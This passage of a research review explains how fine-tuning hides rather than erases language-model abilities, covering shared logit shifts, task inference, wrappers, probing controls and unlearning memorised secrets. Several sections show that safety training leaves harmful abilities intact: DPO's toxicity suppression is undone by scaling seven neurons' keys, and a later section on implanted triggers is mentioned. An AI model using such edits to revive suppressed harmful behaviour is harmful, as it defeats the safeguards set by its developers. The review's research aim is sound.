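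Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts of the new facts point confidently to wrong answers. Shrinking them improves the predictions, so training keeps enlarging the shift. Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and shrinking them does harm. Training then reduces the shift, and because the old facts share it, they return too. Palit and colleagues derived an approximate equation for this:

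ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here d is the number of dimensions. The margin γ_sh measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. At first γ_sh is positive, which starts the shift, but it drops to nearly zero once the predictions move to the correct half of the vocabulary. After that, s grows while γ_ind is negative and shrinks once γ_ind turns positive. Without normalisation, the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in simulations of this case the old facts never recovered.

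Even with normalisation, recovery is incomplete. Training reverses the shift less strongly as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The readout also becomes biased towards the new answers, and nothing reverses this bias. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

### Why erosion does lasting damage

The overlap between two keys is only approximately α. The small differences vary between pairs of facts and move each old hidden state in its own direction. Nothing counteracts these changes, so they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors. The damage here depends on the content of the new facts, whereas Luo and colleagues attributed the slow damage in their grammar to noise. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer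 to a random new fact.

Preventing the collapse does not preserve the old facts in the long run. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every update, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled only 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the intervention. Replaying some of the old facts during fine-tuning also mainly reduced the collapse. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into every batch raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

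### Subtracting the shift from a transformer

In the transformer trained on biographies, the researchers measured how fine-tuning had changed the logits of every fact in A, averaged these changes over all facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. When they instead kept only the average change, recall collapsed and recovered, but fell less far than in the trained model. Evidently the average change leaves the correct answers for old facts scoring only slightly above wrong ones, and changes specific to each fact then push many of them below.

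This transformer had attention layers but lacked the feed-forward layers that ordinary language models also have. In a version with both types of layer, recall of A fell only to 53%, and subtracting the shift raised it to 99%.

The timing of the recovery also fits the explanation. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came between steps 34 and 100, but the model had learned a similar share of the new facts by then, between 36% and 44%. This suggests that the collapse ends because of progress on the new facts, rather than after a set number of steps. The share depends on how many new facts there are, and rose to 89% with 125 new people instead of 500. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper.

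These experiments may also explain why Zucchet and colleagues saw stable attention patterns. In the attention-only transformer, resetting the weights that determine what attention adds to the hidden states removed 84% of the shift, compared with only 11% for the weights that determine which tokens it attends to. Attention layers can therefore cause a collapse while their attention patterns hardly change.

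### Removing one direction from OLMo 2 1B

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. In one run, they fine-tuned it on 250 invented people with random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In another, they used real products whose manufacturers the model could not name. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to any tracked fact.

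Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, because the training text made the model more likely to continue a sentence with an answer. Recall then fell in both runs.

The prompts for the old facts varied too much for the researchers to subtract a single average shift, so they edited the weights instead. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The largest piece is the change's top singular direction. If learning the new facts adds the same shift for all of them, this piece should produce much of it. The researchers removed this piece from the change to each of the 112 matrices in the model's layers. It made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they removed a random piece of the same size.

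| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled, as trained | Top direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The random edit made no difference, so the improvement depends on which direction the researchers remove. But removing the top direction also lowered the model's recall of the new facts about invented people, from 90% to 40% at step 400. This might suggest that the edit simply returned the model to an earlier stage of training.

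The researchers compared the edited model with the model during ordinary training, at the point where both recalled 34% of the new product facts. The edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, while the model in ordinary training recalled only 73%. The edit therefore did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. However, it requires the original weights, so only someone with a copy of the model from before fine-tuning could retrieve the old facts this way.

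### Invented people and real products

Without any edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training on the invented people, but kept declining during training on the real products, even after the model had learned every new product fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how informative the names are. An invented person's name gives no clue to the employer, so once the shift has moved the predictions to the new answers, it cannot help the model choose among them. A product's name, such as that of a car, often suggests its manufacturer. The shared direction therefore stays useful, and training doesn't push the model to undo the shift.

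The equation for the minimal model gives the same result. If γ_sh stays above zero and γ_ind turns positive, the shift settles at σγ_sh/γ_ind instead of shrinking towards zero. For example, if γ_sh is half of γ_ind, the shift settles at half the length of the individual part.

Most real training text probably resembles the products more than the invented people. In customer-service transcripts, the type of complaint helps predict the remedy, so "subpoena" might stay hidden as long as training continues, even if the model still stores what it learned about the word. This is speculative, because Palit and colleagues tested only one pre-trained model, and their two sets of new facts differed in more than how much the names revealed. They also call their minimal model deliberately extreme and expect normalisation to produce less recovery on real data, although they think the collapse may be more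 general.

### How much ordinary forgetting is a common shift?

If later training mainly shifted the output towards some words and away from others, adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's logit should undo much of the damage. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, fitted such corrections to 14 pairs of open models with 1 to 7 billion weights, each pair being an original model and a version with further training. The corrections recovered at most 9.8% of the lost ability to predict web text. Adjusting the models' overall confidence as well raised the maximum to 36%. Both adjustments together recovered only about 1% for the models with further training on mathematics, which had lost the most.

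Yang measured how well the models predict general text, not how well they recall facts. A shift that occurs only after certain kinds of questions, such as those about employers, would not show up as a single penalty in every context. Still, the results suggest that a fixed penalty like the one on "sue" in the two-word example accounts for little of the forgetting in these models.

Some of the losses in larger models look more like erosion. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on a mixture of known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy levelled off once the model had learned them, but did not recover.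 The new facts covered the same kinds of relation as the old ones, so many of the answers probably overlapped, as they do for set C.

The model forgot more when the new names were more similar to familiar ones. When it learned facts about invented cities with plausible names, such as Bergadena, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb42 caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts, so a simple lack of storage space is an unlikely cause. In the minimal model, too, new facts do more damage to old ones when their keys overlap more. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training, and the model still learned the new facts.

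In the readout, each token has its own row of weights, and training can also damage the rows for words missing from the new text. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several models on Korean text while freezing different groups of weights. In five settings with models of up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the readout weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mainly to tokens rare in the new text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Training only pushes the logit of an absent token down, and with Adam even a tiny gradient moves the weights by a full step.

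By contrast, the readout weights for the old answers in Palit and colleagues' minimal model changed by only about 5% during the collapse. That model was trained without Adam, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the OLMo experiment used Adam and most of the old facts still came back without any edit to the readout. The language of the new text probably matters more. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions instead, freezing the readout prevented much less forgetting.

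Customer-service transcripts are also in English, but they might never contain "subpoena", so the readout weights for that word could still drift. Editing the affected rows of those weights after training recovered less than 5% of what Han and colleagues' models had lost. A word lost this way may be harder to recover than one hidden by a shift shared across words.

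## How a prompt decides which stored ability is used

A model can also stop using a word because it misidentifies the kind of text the prompt calls for. If someone gives the customer-service model the opening of a court report, it may continue as if a customer were complaining. It is then unlikely to use "subpoena", even though it might have completed the report well if it had identified the text correctly.

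A prompt can keep a concept out of a model's output even without later training. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that told models to avoid certain concepts. Linear probes could still detect these concepts in the hidden states, and detected them better than after matched prompts that didn't include them. This is partly unsurprising because an instruction to avoid a word usually contains that word, but the experiments also included indirect instructions as a control.

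### Inferring the task

The idea that a model works out its task from the prompt comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the language model GPT-3 ranks "Polish" highest. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that the model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples, here the usual pattern of a short biography. Its prediction is then an average over all the concepts it knows:

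P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

A model's response to a prompt depends on what it can do with a concept and on the probability it assigns to that concept given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that, for a family of artificial documents, the right concept comes to determine the prediction as the prompt includes more examples. A prompt may follow an example ending in "German" with one starting with "Mahatma Gandhi", which real documents rarely do, but the result still holds if each example reveals enough about the concept to outweigh the odd format. They did not study later training, but it could weaken the ability itself or lower the probability the model assigns to the concept.

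Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to court reports and customer-service transcripts, and each legal sentence in the prompt is four times as probable in a court report as in a transcript. After one such sentence, the probability of a court report is 80%. If later training changes the starting odds to 1,000 to 1 in favor of transcripts, the same sentence raises the probability of a court report to only 0.4%. Five such sentences raise it to about 50%, and seven to 94%. The model can still write court reports as well as before, but the prompt must contain much more evidence of a court report before the model writes one.

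### Regression problems in disguise

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that later training skews how a model infers which task a prompt calls for. They tested this on transformers that solve linear regression problems. Each prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs related by hidden weights, then gives a new input, and the transformer has to predict its output. In pre-training, the hidden weights came either from a short fixed list or from a continuous range.

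The best strategy for this mixture is to compute two predictions and average them:

prediction = g × (prediction from the list) + (1 − g) × (prediction from general regression),

where g is the probability, given the examples, that the weights came from the list. Kotha and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer only on problems from the list. It improved on those and got worse at the general problems, especially those that resembled problems from the list. A skewed estimate of g would produce this pattern, because problems that look nothing like the list are hard to mistake for it.

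If general regression has survived, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should bring it back. Kotha and colleagues therefore multiplied every output in the prompt by a constant and divided the transformer's answer by the same constant, a technique they call conjugate prompting. For example, suppose the list of slopes used in fine-tuning contains 1, and the examples in the prompt follow a slope of 1.2. For an input of 5, a fine-tuned transformer that assumes the listed slope answers 5, but the correct answer is 6. Multiplying the outputs by ten makes the slope 12, which is far from anything on the list. General regression then gives 60, and dividing by ten gives 6. In the experiments, this scaling recovered part of the lost performance. Scaling adds no information about the answer, so the fine-tuned transformer must still have had the ability.

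### Translated prompts

For language models, Kotha and colleagues disguised prompts by translating them into other languages, because most fine-tuning text is in English. They first tested models fine-tuned to follow instructions, using prompts whose examples pointed to one task but whose last line could also be read as an instruction to do something else. Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow the examples, but translating the prompts reduced this loss. They also compared a general model with a version trained further on computer code. The code-trained version was worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and this loss was also smaller in other languages.

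This evidence is weaker than the regression result. Multiplying outputs by a constant leaves a regression problem essentially unchanged, but a model may use partly different knowledge in French than in English. Pre-trained models are also often worse in other languages, so their performance there has less room to fall. A smaller loss in French therefore need not mean that the English ability survived and went unused because of a mistaken inference. If a model writes "assignation" in French, that is evidence that it retains some knowledge of court summonses, but perhaps not that it can still use "subpoena".

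In more recent models, switching to another language does not always stop the fine-tuned behaviour. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. When they gave the models meal descriptions in other languages and asked for answers in the same language, the share of answers in the requested language fell from 77.3% before fine-tuning to 1.9% afterwards. However, the prompts were only partly translated, because the instructions around each description were in English.

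The same models also treated unrelated requests as nutrition questions, and could answer "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. One of them, Qwen3-8B, recognised 99.6% of non-food requests before fine-tuning but only 10.7% afterwards. This looks very much like a mistaken inference about the task, although the output alone cannot rule out that fine-tuning also damaged the ability to answer other requests.

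Tang and colleagues restored most of the lost abilities by passing the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then wrote the final response. This is useful in practice, but it does not show that the abilities were latent in the fine-tuned model, because they came from the original model's weights. *HyperRepair* (2026) proposes to keep the fine-tuned weights frozen and add a correction whose strength depends on the prompt. It generates the correction from differences between the two models' activations, so any recovered abilities could also come partly from the original model.

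### Function vectors

A direct test of the hypothesis has to separate the two factors in Xie and colleagues' formula inside the network. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues attempted this in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), using function vectors, which summarise a task as a single list of numbers. To find one, they gave a model a prompt with shuffled example answers, so that the model usually failed. They then replaced one attention head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of these average outputs for the ten heads with the largest effects.

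Researchers fine-tuned two Llama 2 models, a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on one series of tasks after another. Scores on older tasks fell as the function vectors for those tasks moved away from their original values, and tended to recover when the vectors moved back. In one series, the smaller Llama 2 model's score at counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% of it two tasks later. Erasure of the skill would not explain this recovery unless the intervening tasks happened to teach it again.

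Jiang and colleagues added an old task's original function vector to the hidden states during use, which raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, by 7.3 points on average. Because this vector came from the original model, it might have supplied some of what was missing. They also subtracted the function vector of the task the model had just learned, which adds nothing from the original model. In one case this raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them. The subtraction result is good evidence that overshadowing occurs, but the recovery was partial, so training may also have damaged the old ability.

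Jiang and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 2 model on a series of classification tasks. Its HellaSwag score then fell from 58 to 47 without examples in the prompt, but from 59 to 24 with five examples. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) had also found that adding examples failed to restore performance after successive fine-tuning. If later training had only given the model a fixed bias towards the new task, examples should have helped to correct it, as the seven legal sentences did above. So the model must also have become worse at working out the task from examples, or at using them once it had done so.

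The change in a function vector can be interpreted in two ways, because the vector depends on which heads are active and on what those heads compute. Jiang and colleagues think the prompt no longer activates the task, while *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) treats a large change as a possible sign that the circuit for the task has been damaged or erased. Only an intervention that restores the old behaviour, such as the subtraction, can help decide between these interpretations.

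Most of Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. That may protect old abilities better than training all the weights would.

### A wrapper around the old ability

A different explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the old ability running and adds a small step that changes its result. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, call this step a wrapper. If the old ability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model outputs g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. They count an ability as present, even if it is latent, when a linear readout trained on some layer's hidden states gives the correct result for every input of the relevant kind.

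The researchers built their simplest models without training, using Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The initial network counted how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, and they then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, the count of "b" exceeded the count of "a" by the same amount in every string. If the difference is always 1, for instance, a network can get every answer right by counting "a" and adding 1. The attention patterns showed that the fine-tuned network usually still attended to "a". It changed what it attended to only when the two counts were unrelated and the learning rate was high enough.

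In the second setup, the network learned its abilities when Jain and colleagues pre-trained a transformer on strings from an artificial grammar. Tokens at the start of each string stated the task and the letter concerned. In the case most favourable to a wrapper, 99.9% of the counting problems in pre-training concerned "a" and 0.1% concerned "b". They then fine-tuned the network to count "b" in strings that often had exactly one more "b" than "a". Its accuracy at counting "a" quickly collapsed. The prompt still named "a", so ambiguity cannot explain the failure. Either the network had learned to disregard the label, or something later in the network was altering the result.

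To look for a wrapper, the researchers searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the network's ability to count "a". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, and the network then got worse at the new task. Deleting neurons adds no knowledge, so the rest of the network must still have been able to count "a". A linear probe could also recover the number of "a"s from the hidden states, usually about as well as in the pre-trained network.

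These results depended on the learning rate, which Jain and colleagues set to one hundredth or one tenth of the average pre-training rate. At the lower rate, the old count survived in nearly the same form. At the higher rate, the probe became less accurate if the network had rarely counted "b" in pre-training, which suggests that fine-tuning had begun to change the ability itself. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate delays the loss of hidden representations. However, Jain and colleagues did not try to separate steady change from noise.

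They also retrained the fine-tuned networks to count "a", and compared them with a network that had learned to count "b" first and "a" afterwards. The comparison network reached perfect accuracy after 4,500 steps, and only at the higher learning rate. Networks that had often counted "b" in pre-training recovered the old ability in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. The advantage over the comparison network was much smaller for this second group, in which the wrapper also did most to hide the ability.

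The tasks were unusually favorable to wrappers, because adding 1 to an existing count is much easier than learning to count something else. Real fine-tuning may seldom offer such a shortcut, so Jain and colleagues also tested models that write stories.

### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues pre-trained language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, to write stories with requested features, such as a bad ending or a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method only filtered twists out of the fine-tuning data. The others combined filtering with randomisation or with a procedure they call "mix and match".

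The researchers trained probes to detect twists in the models' hidden states, and did the same for two comparison models, one whose pre-training data included stories with twists and one whose data did not. None of the three methods removed a meaningful amount of information about twists at the lower learning rate, and they removed somewhat more at the higher rate. The researchers then trained the models to write twists again and used a classifier to measure the share of stories that contained one. The shares for the higher learning rate were as follows.

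| Steps of retraining | Filtering | Filtering and randomisation | Filtering and mix and match | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 12% | 31% | 12% |
| 30 | 81% | 56% | 88% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 82% | 75% | 75% | 81% |

Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the models relearned twists faster than the comparison model. For two of the methods, the advantage is hard to interpret because the models were still writing twists in 44% and 31% of stories when retraining began. Randomisation gives the fairest comparison, since it had reduced the share to that of the model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% with randomisation and 31% for the comparison model. But nearly all the percentages in the table are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, so the difference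 may be nine stories against five.

The prediction loss is better evidence because in the fine-tuned models it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models did not reach. Together with the probes, this makes it likely that the fine-tuned models had kept much of what they had learned about twists. It does not show that the change was a wrapper in the narrow sense, because the revival would look similar if the suppression were spread over the whole network.

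### Steering around toxic vectors

In the third study from this period, the later training taught a model to avoid toxic (abusive or obscene) text without giving it a new task. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 355 million weights, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a model sees pairs of continuations and learns to make the preferred one more probable and the other less so. Here, the preferred continuations were ordinary and the others were toxic.

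The explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, which process each token's hidden state separately. Each neuron i in such a layer has a key k_i and a value v_i. For a hidden state x, the layer adds

Σ σ(x · k_i) v_i

to the hidden state, where σ is a function that passes on positive numbers and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. The key therefore determines when a neuron is active, and the value determines which words it then makes more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and found 128 values that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these values promoted swear words and insults.

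DPO lowered the toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Yet every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the value vectors that promoted toxic words had hardly changed. Instead, small changes in many earlier neurons together shifted the hidden states away from the keys of those value vectors, which made the toxic neurons less active.

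To show that the toxic values still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven of these neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of general fluency. Multiplying a key by a positive number changes how strongly the neuron activates, but not which hidden states activate it, so DPO can't have silenced these seven neurons completely. The edit shows that they can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

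Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, using GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. In each model before DPO, they picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe and set each one's activity to its average level after DPO. If so, this change should have removed most of the toxicity that DPO removes.

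| Model | Share of DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% |

The rest came from slight changes across the feed-forward layers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, with a net reduction. Some neurons promoted toxic words less, while others more strongly opposed them. When the researchers copied over the new activity of all the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell about as far as under DPO, or further, partly because they had left out the neurons that contributed more. A stronger check used no information from the trained model. In Llama, adjusting 55% of neurons by 1% each, in directions given by the probe, lowered toxicity exactly as much as DPO had, though the text scored somewhat worse on one measure of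 quality.

Yang and colleagues dispute how the suppression works, but their reanalysis supports Lee and colleagues' claim that the ability survives. The values before and after training again had a similarity of 0.99, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as thinly masked. Their account is limited because it treats toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, so the neurons no longer fell into clear groups.

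### Where the explanations differ

All three lines of research found that an ability could disappear from the output with little change to the part of the network that provided it. They differ on what later training adds, and therefore on what should restore the ability. Suppose the customer-service model has stopped writing "subpoena". If it now processes every prompt as a service request, a sufficiently different prompt should restore the word. If a wrapper replaces "subpoena" with "refund" whatever the prompt, rewording the prompt may not help, but deleting a few neurons should. If the suppression consists of slight changes in hundreds of thousands of neurons, no small group of them will be responsible, but shifting many hidden states in one direction might undo it.

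The explanations can also be true at the same time. A wrapper that acts only when the prompt resembles the fine-tuning text would look like mistaken task inference to someone who sees only the model's outputs. Many small changes to the model could produce either one. Studies that implant rare triggers, described in a later section, deliberately make a model's behavior depend on the prompt in this way.

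Some of the disagreement may come from the training methods. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its original output probabilities, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this favours small changes spread over many layers. The fine-tuning that produced wrappers had no such penalty. Nobody has yet checked this explanation by training the same model both ways on the same task and applying all these tests to each version.

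The evidence that abilities survive also has a weakness. Each study that looked inside networks drew much of its evidence from training that used a low learning rate, LoRA or a penalty for moving away from the original model, all of which limit how much a network can change. Representations that look intact may also decay with longer training, as those in Luo and colleagues' grammar did. The internal tests covered models with at most 13 billion weights, so it is still unknown whether the largest commercial systems suppress words in any of these ways.

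## What probes and feature dictionaries can show

Several of the studies above used probes to show that a concept had survived later training. But a probe can succeed for other reasons, so its accuracy is informative only when compared with suitable controls.

To build a probe for legal disputes, a researcher collects texts about disputes and similar texts about other things, runs them through the model and saves the hidden state h from one layer. The probe then computes

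p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights as long as the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a probability. A score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the model unchanged.

The researcher then has to test the probe on new texts. A hidden state often contains thousands of numbers, so with only a few hundred examples, some choice of w will separate almost any two groups of texts, even groups chosen at random. *RAPTOR* (2026) warns that linear probes can be brittle under these conditions. Researchers usually report accuracy or the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

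### Controls

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels of the training texts. Accuracy on new texts should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its hidden states still depend on the words in the prompt. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) measured how much better a probe could recognise memorised texts than it could tell unmemorised paraphrases apart. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, this advantage averaged 0.323 across layers. In a random network of the same design, it averaged 0.188, so more than half of the effect did not depend on training. But in the last layer, the advantage was 0.241 in the trained network and slightly negative in the random one.

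Neither control shows what the model learned before the later training, so researchers need a comparison model here too. Suppose a probe for legal enforcement reaches 90% accuracy on the customer-service model. If it reaches 85% on a comparable model that never read about courts, only the five-point difference can count as evidence that the concept survived.

A researcher can also fit a probe before the later training and apply it unchanged afterwards. This probe can miss a concept whose direction has changed, as may happen in reinforcement learning, so the researcher should also fit a new one. If only the new probe succeeds, the representation has probably changed direction. Luo and colleagues' q^R avoids this problem because it compares hidden states directly.

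Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test with a more elaborate reader, in which one network describes a hidden state in words and another reconstructs the hidden state from the description. For three of the four models, a reader trained on the original model worked about as well on lightly fine-tuned versions. It did worse on versions of the fourth, Llama 3.3 70B, especially when the prompt concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. It failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had received over 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, much of it on code. So if a probe trained on the original model fails after such extensive training, that is only weak evidence that the concept is gone.

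### When the probe reads the prompt

A probe may only be detecting words in the prompt. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that a probe may even do best at the layer where the two groups of texts being compared differ most in wording.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect* illustrates the problem. Its probes distinguished prompts that evoked a concept from similar prompts that did not, with a mean AUC of 0.86 across 17 categories of concept in Llama 3.1 8B. To test suppression, the paper also compared prompts that told the model to avoid a concept with prompts that left the concept out. Using the hidden state of the last token, the probes gave the "avoid" prompts scores up to 0.278 higher. This difference peaked in the first few layers and then shrank. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens raised it to 0.632, but the average included the tokens that named the concept.

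In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, the scores still rose by up to 0.529 when the instruction described the concept without naming it, for instance as a large mammal living in arctic regions. But such a description also supplies the concept's meaning. The study also doesn't show whether a concept can survive later training, because it used an instruction rather than training to suppress the concept.

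*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used a stricter test in its study of causal reasoning. It paired each prompt with a minimally edited version that had the opposite correct answer, and the probe's output had to reverse too. For legal disputes, such a pair could be "the tenant sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenant", because a probe that only detected the words would give the same output for both.

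### Information the model does not use

Information can be present in a network without affecting its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) expresses this as

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where Z is the correct answer, R is the final hidden state, S is the set of logits for the possible answers, and Ẑ is the answer with the highest logit. H measures how uncertain Z remains once we know R, S or Ẑ. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so each step can lose information but cannot add any.

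Suppose "refund" always has a logit of 2, while "sue" has a logit of 1 after a lawyer's letter and −3 otherwise. The model always ranks "refund" first, but the readout still responds to the letter by raising the logit of "sue". A probe that detects the letter in the hidden state would therefore not show that later training had broken the readout.

As the tests on BERT showed, a network can encode information that its output doesn't reflect, even without any later training. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. In one setting, when the model chose wrongly, a probe on its last layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that during pre-training, Pythia-6.9B's hidden states encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before its output reflected this. A probe can learn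 any direction that separates the labels, while the model's readout can only use the difference between its weights for the two answers. To show that later training suppressed a concept, a researcher therefore also has to show that the original model expressed it.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses what a probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared the parts of a network that influenced a probe's score with those that influenced the output. Removing parts that influenced only the probe made its score collapse but rarely changed the output. Removing parts that influenced only the output always changed the output but barely affected the probe's score. A network may also use hidden states on which a probe has low accuracy. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain hidden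 states between images changed the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how prominent a concept is. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examined a speech model trained further to identify speakers. A probe could still recover speech sounds from the model's top layers, but these sounds explained almost none of the variation in the hidden states. Later training might therefore make a concept much less prominent even though a probe can still find it.

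### Training on random answers

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove skills from Llama 2 7B. For each of 21 tasks with two possible answers, they fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then on randomly chosen ones. The model's answers to the training questions became nearly random, but the effect on new questions varied widely by task. Accuracy fell to 50% on BoolQ, a reading test, and on several tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but was still 86% on a set of easy science questions.

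Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using hidden states from the fifth-last layer. The probe was about as accurate after the model had been trained on the random answers as it was after pre-training or ordinary fine-tuning, even on tasks where the model itself was now guessing. They concluded that this kind of forgetting is shallow.

The training was also brief. It stopped once accuracy on the test questions fell below 50%, or after 100 passes through the data, and its learning rate was one thirtieth of that used for the correct answers. The probes might have done worse after longer training, as in Luo and colleagues' grammar. The comparison was with earlier versions of the same model rather than one that never had the skill, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from the correct answers it was trained on.

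### Traces of memorised texts

Rupa and Andy asked whether a network that has stopped reproducing a memorised text still carries a trace of it. A probe trained on a single text could detect only that text's words, so they trained each probe on several memorised texts and tested it on another. They paired each text with a paraphrase that the model had not memorised. For instance, the MIT software licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied".

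The probe scored higher than the same test on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases, by an average of 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 medium and 0.30 in Mistral 7B. These tests used only five to eight texts per model, but a test with 30 texts in Pythia-70M also found an advantage. When the researchers matched the vocabulary of memorised and control texts, accuracy was only 59% to 73%, so wording may explain part of the main result.

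They then tried three ways of editing a transformer with about 810,000 weights, which had memorised nine secrets: changing the weights that stored the secrets, training the network to imitate a "clean" one that had never memorised them, and their own method, probe-geometry alignment. They applied probe-geometry alignment either to all of each layer's output or to only the three attention heads most involved in recall. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a network predicts other text, with 1 being perfect. In the last column, the probe's answers are reversed if the probe is wrong more than half the time.

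| Network | Lowest reported probability of a secret | Perplexity | Probe accuracy, last layer | With answers reversed if below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.98 | 1.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Stored secrets edited | 0.00008 | 1.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Same edit, plus removal of 30 probe directions per layer | Below 0.00001 | 8.67 | 56% | 56% |
| Imitating the clean network | 0.00003 | 1.41 | 92% | 92% |
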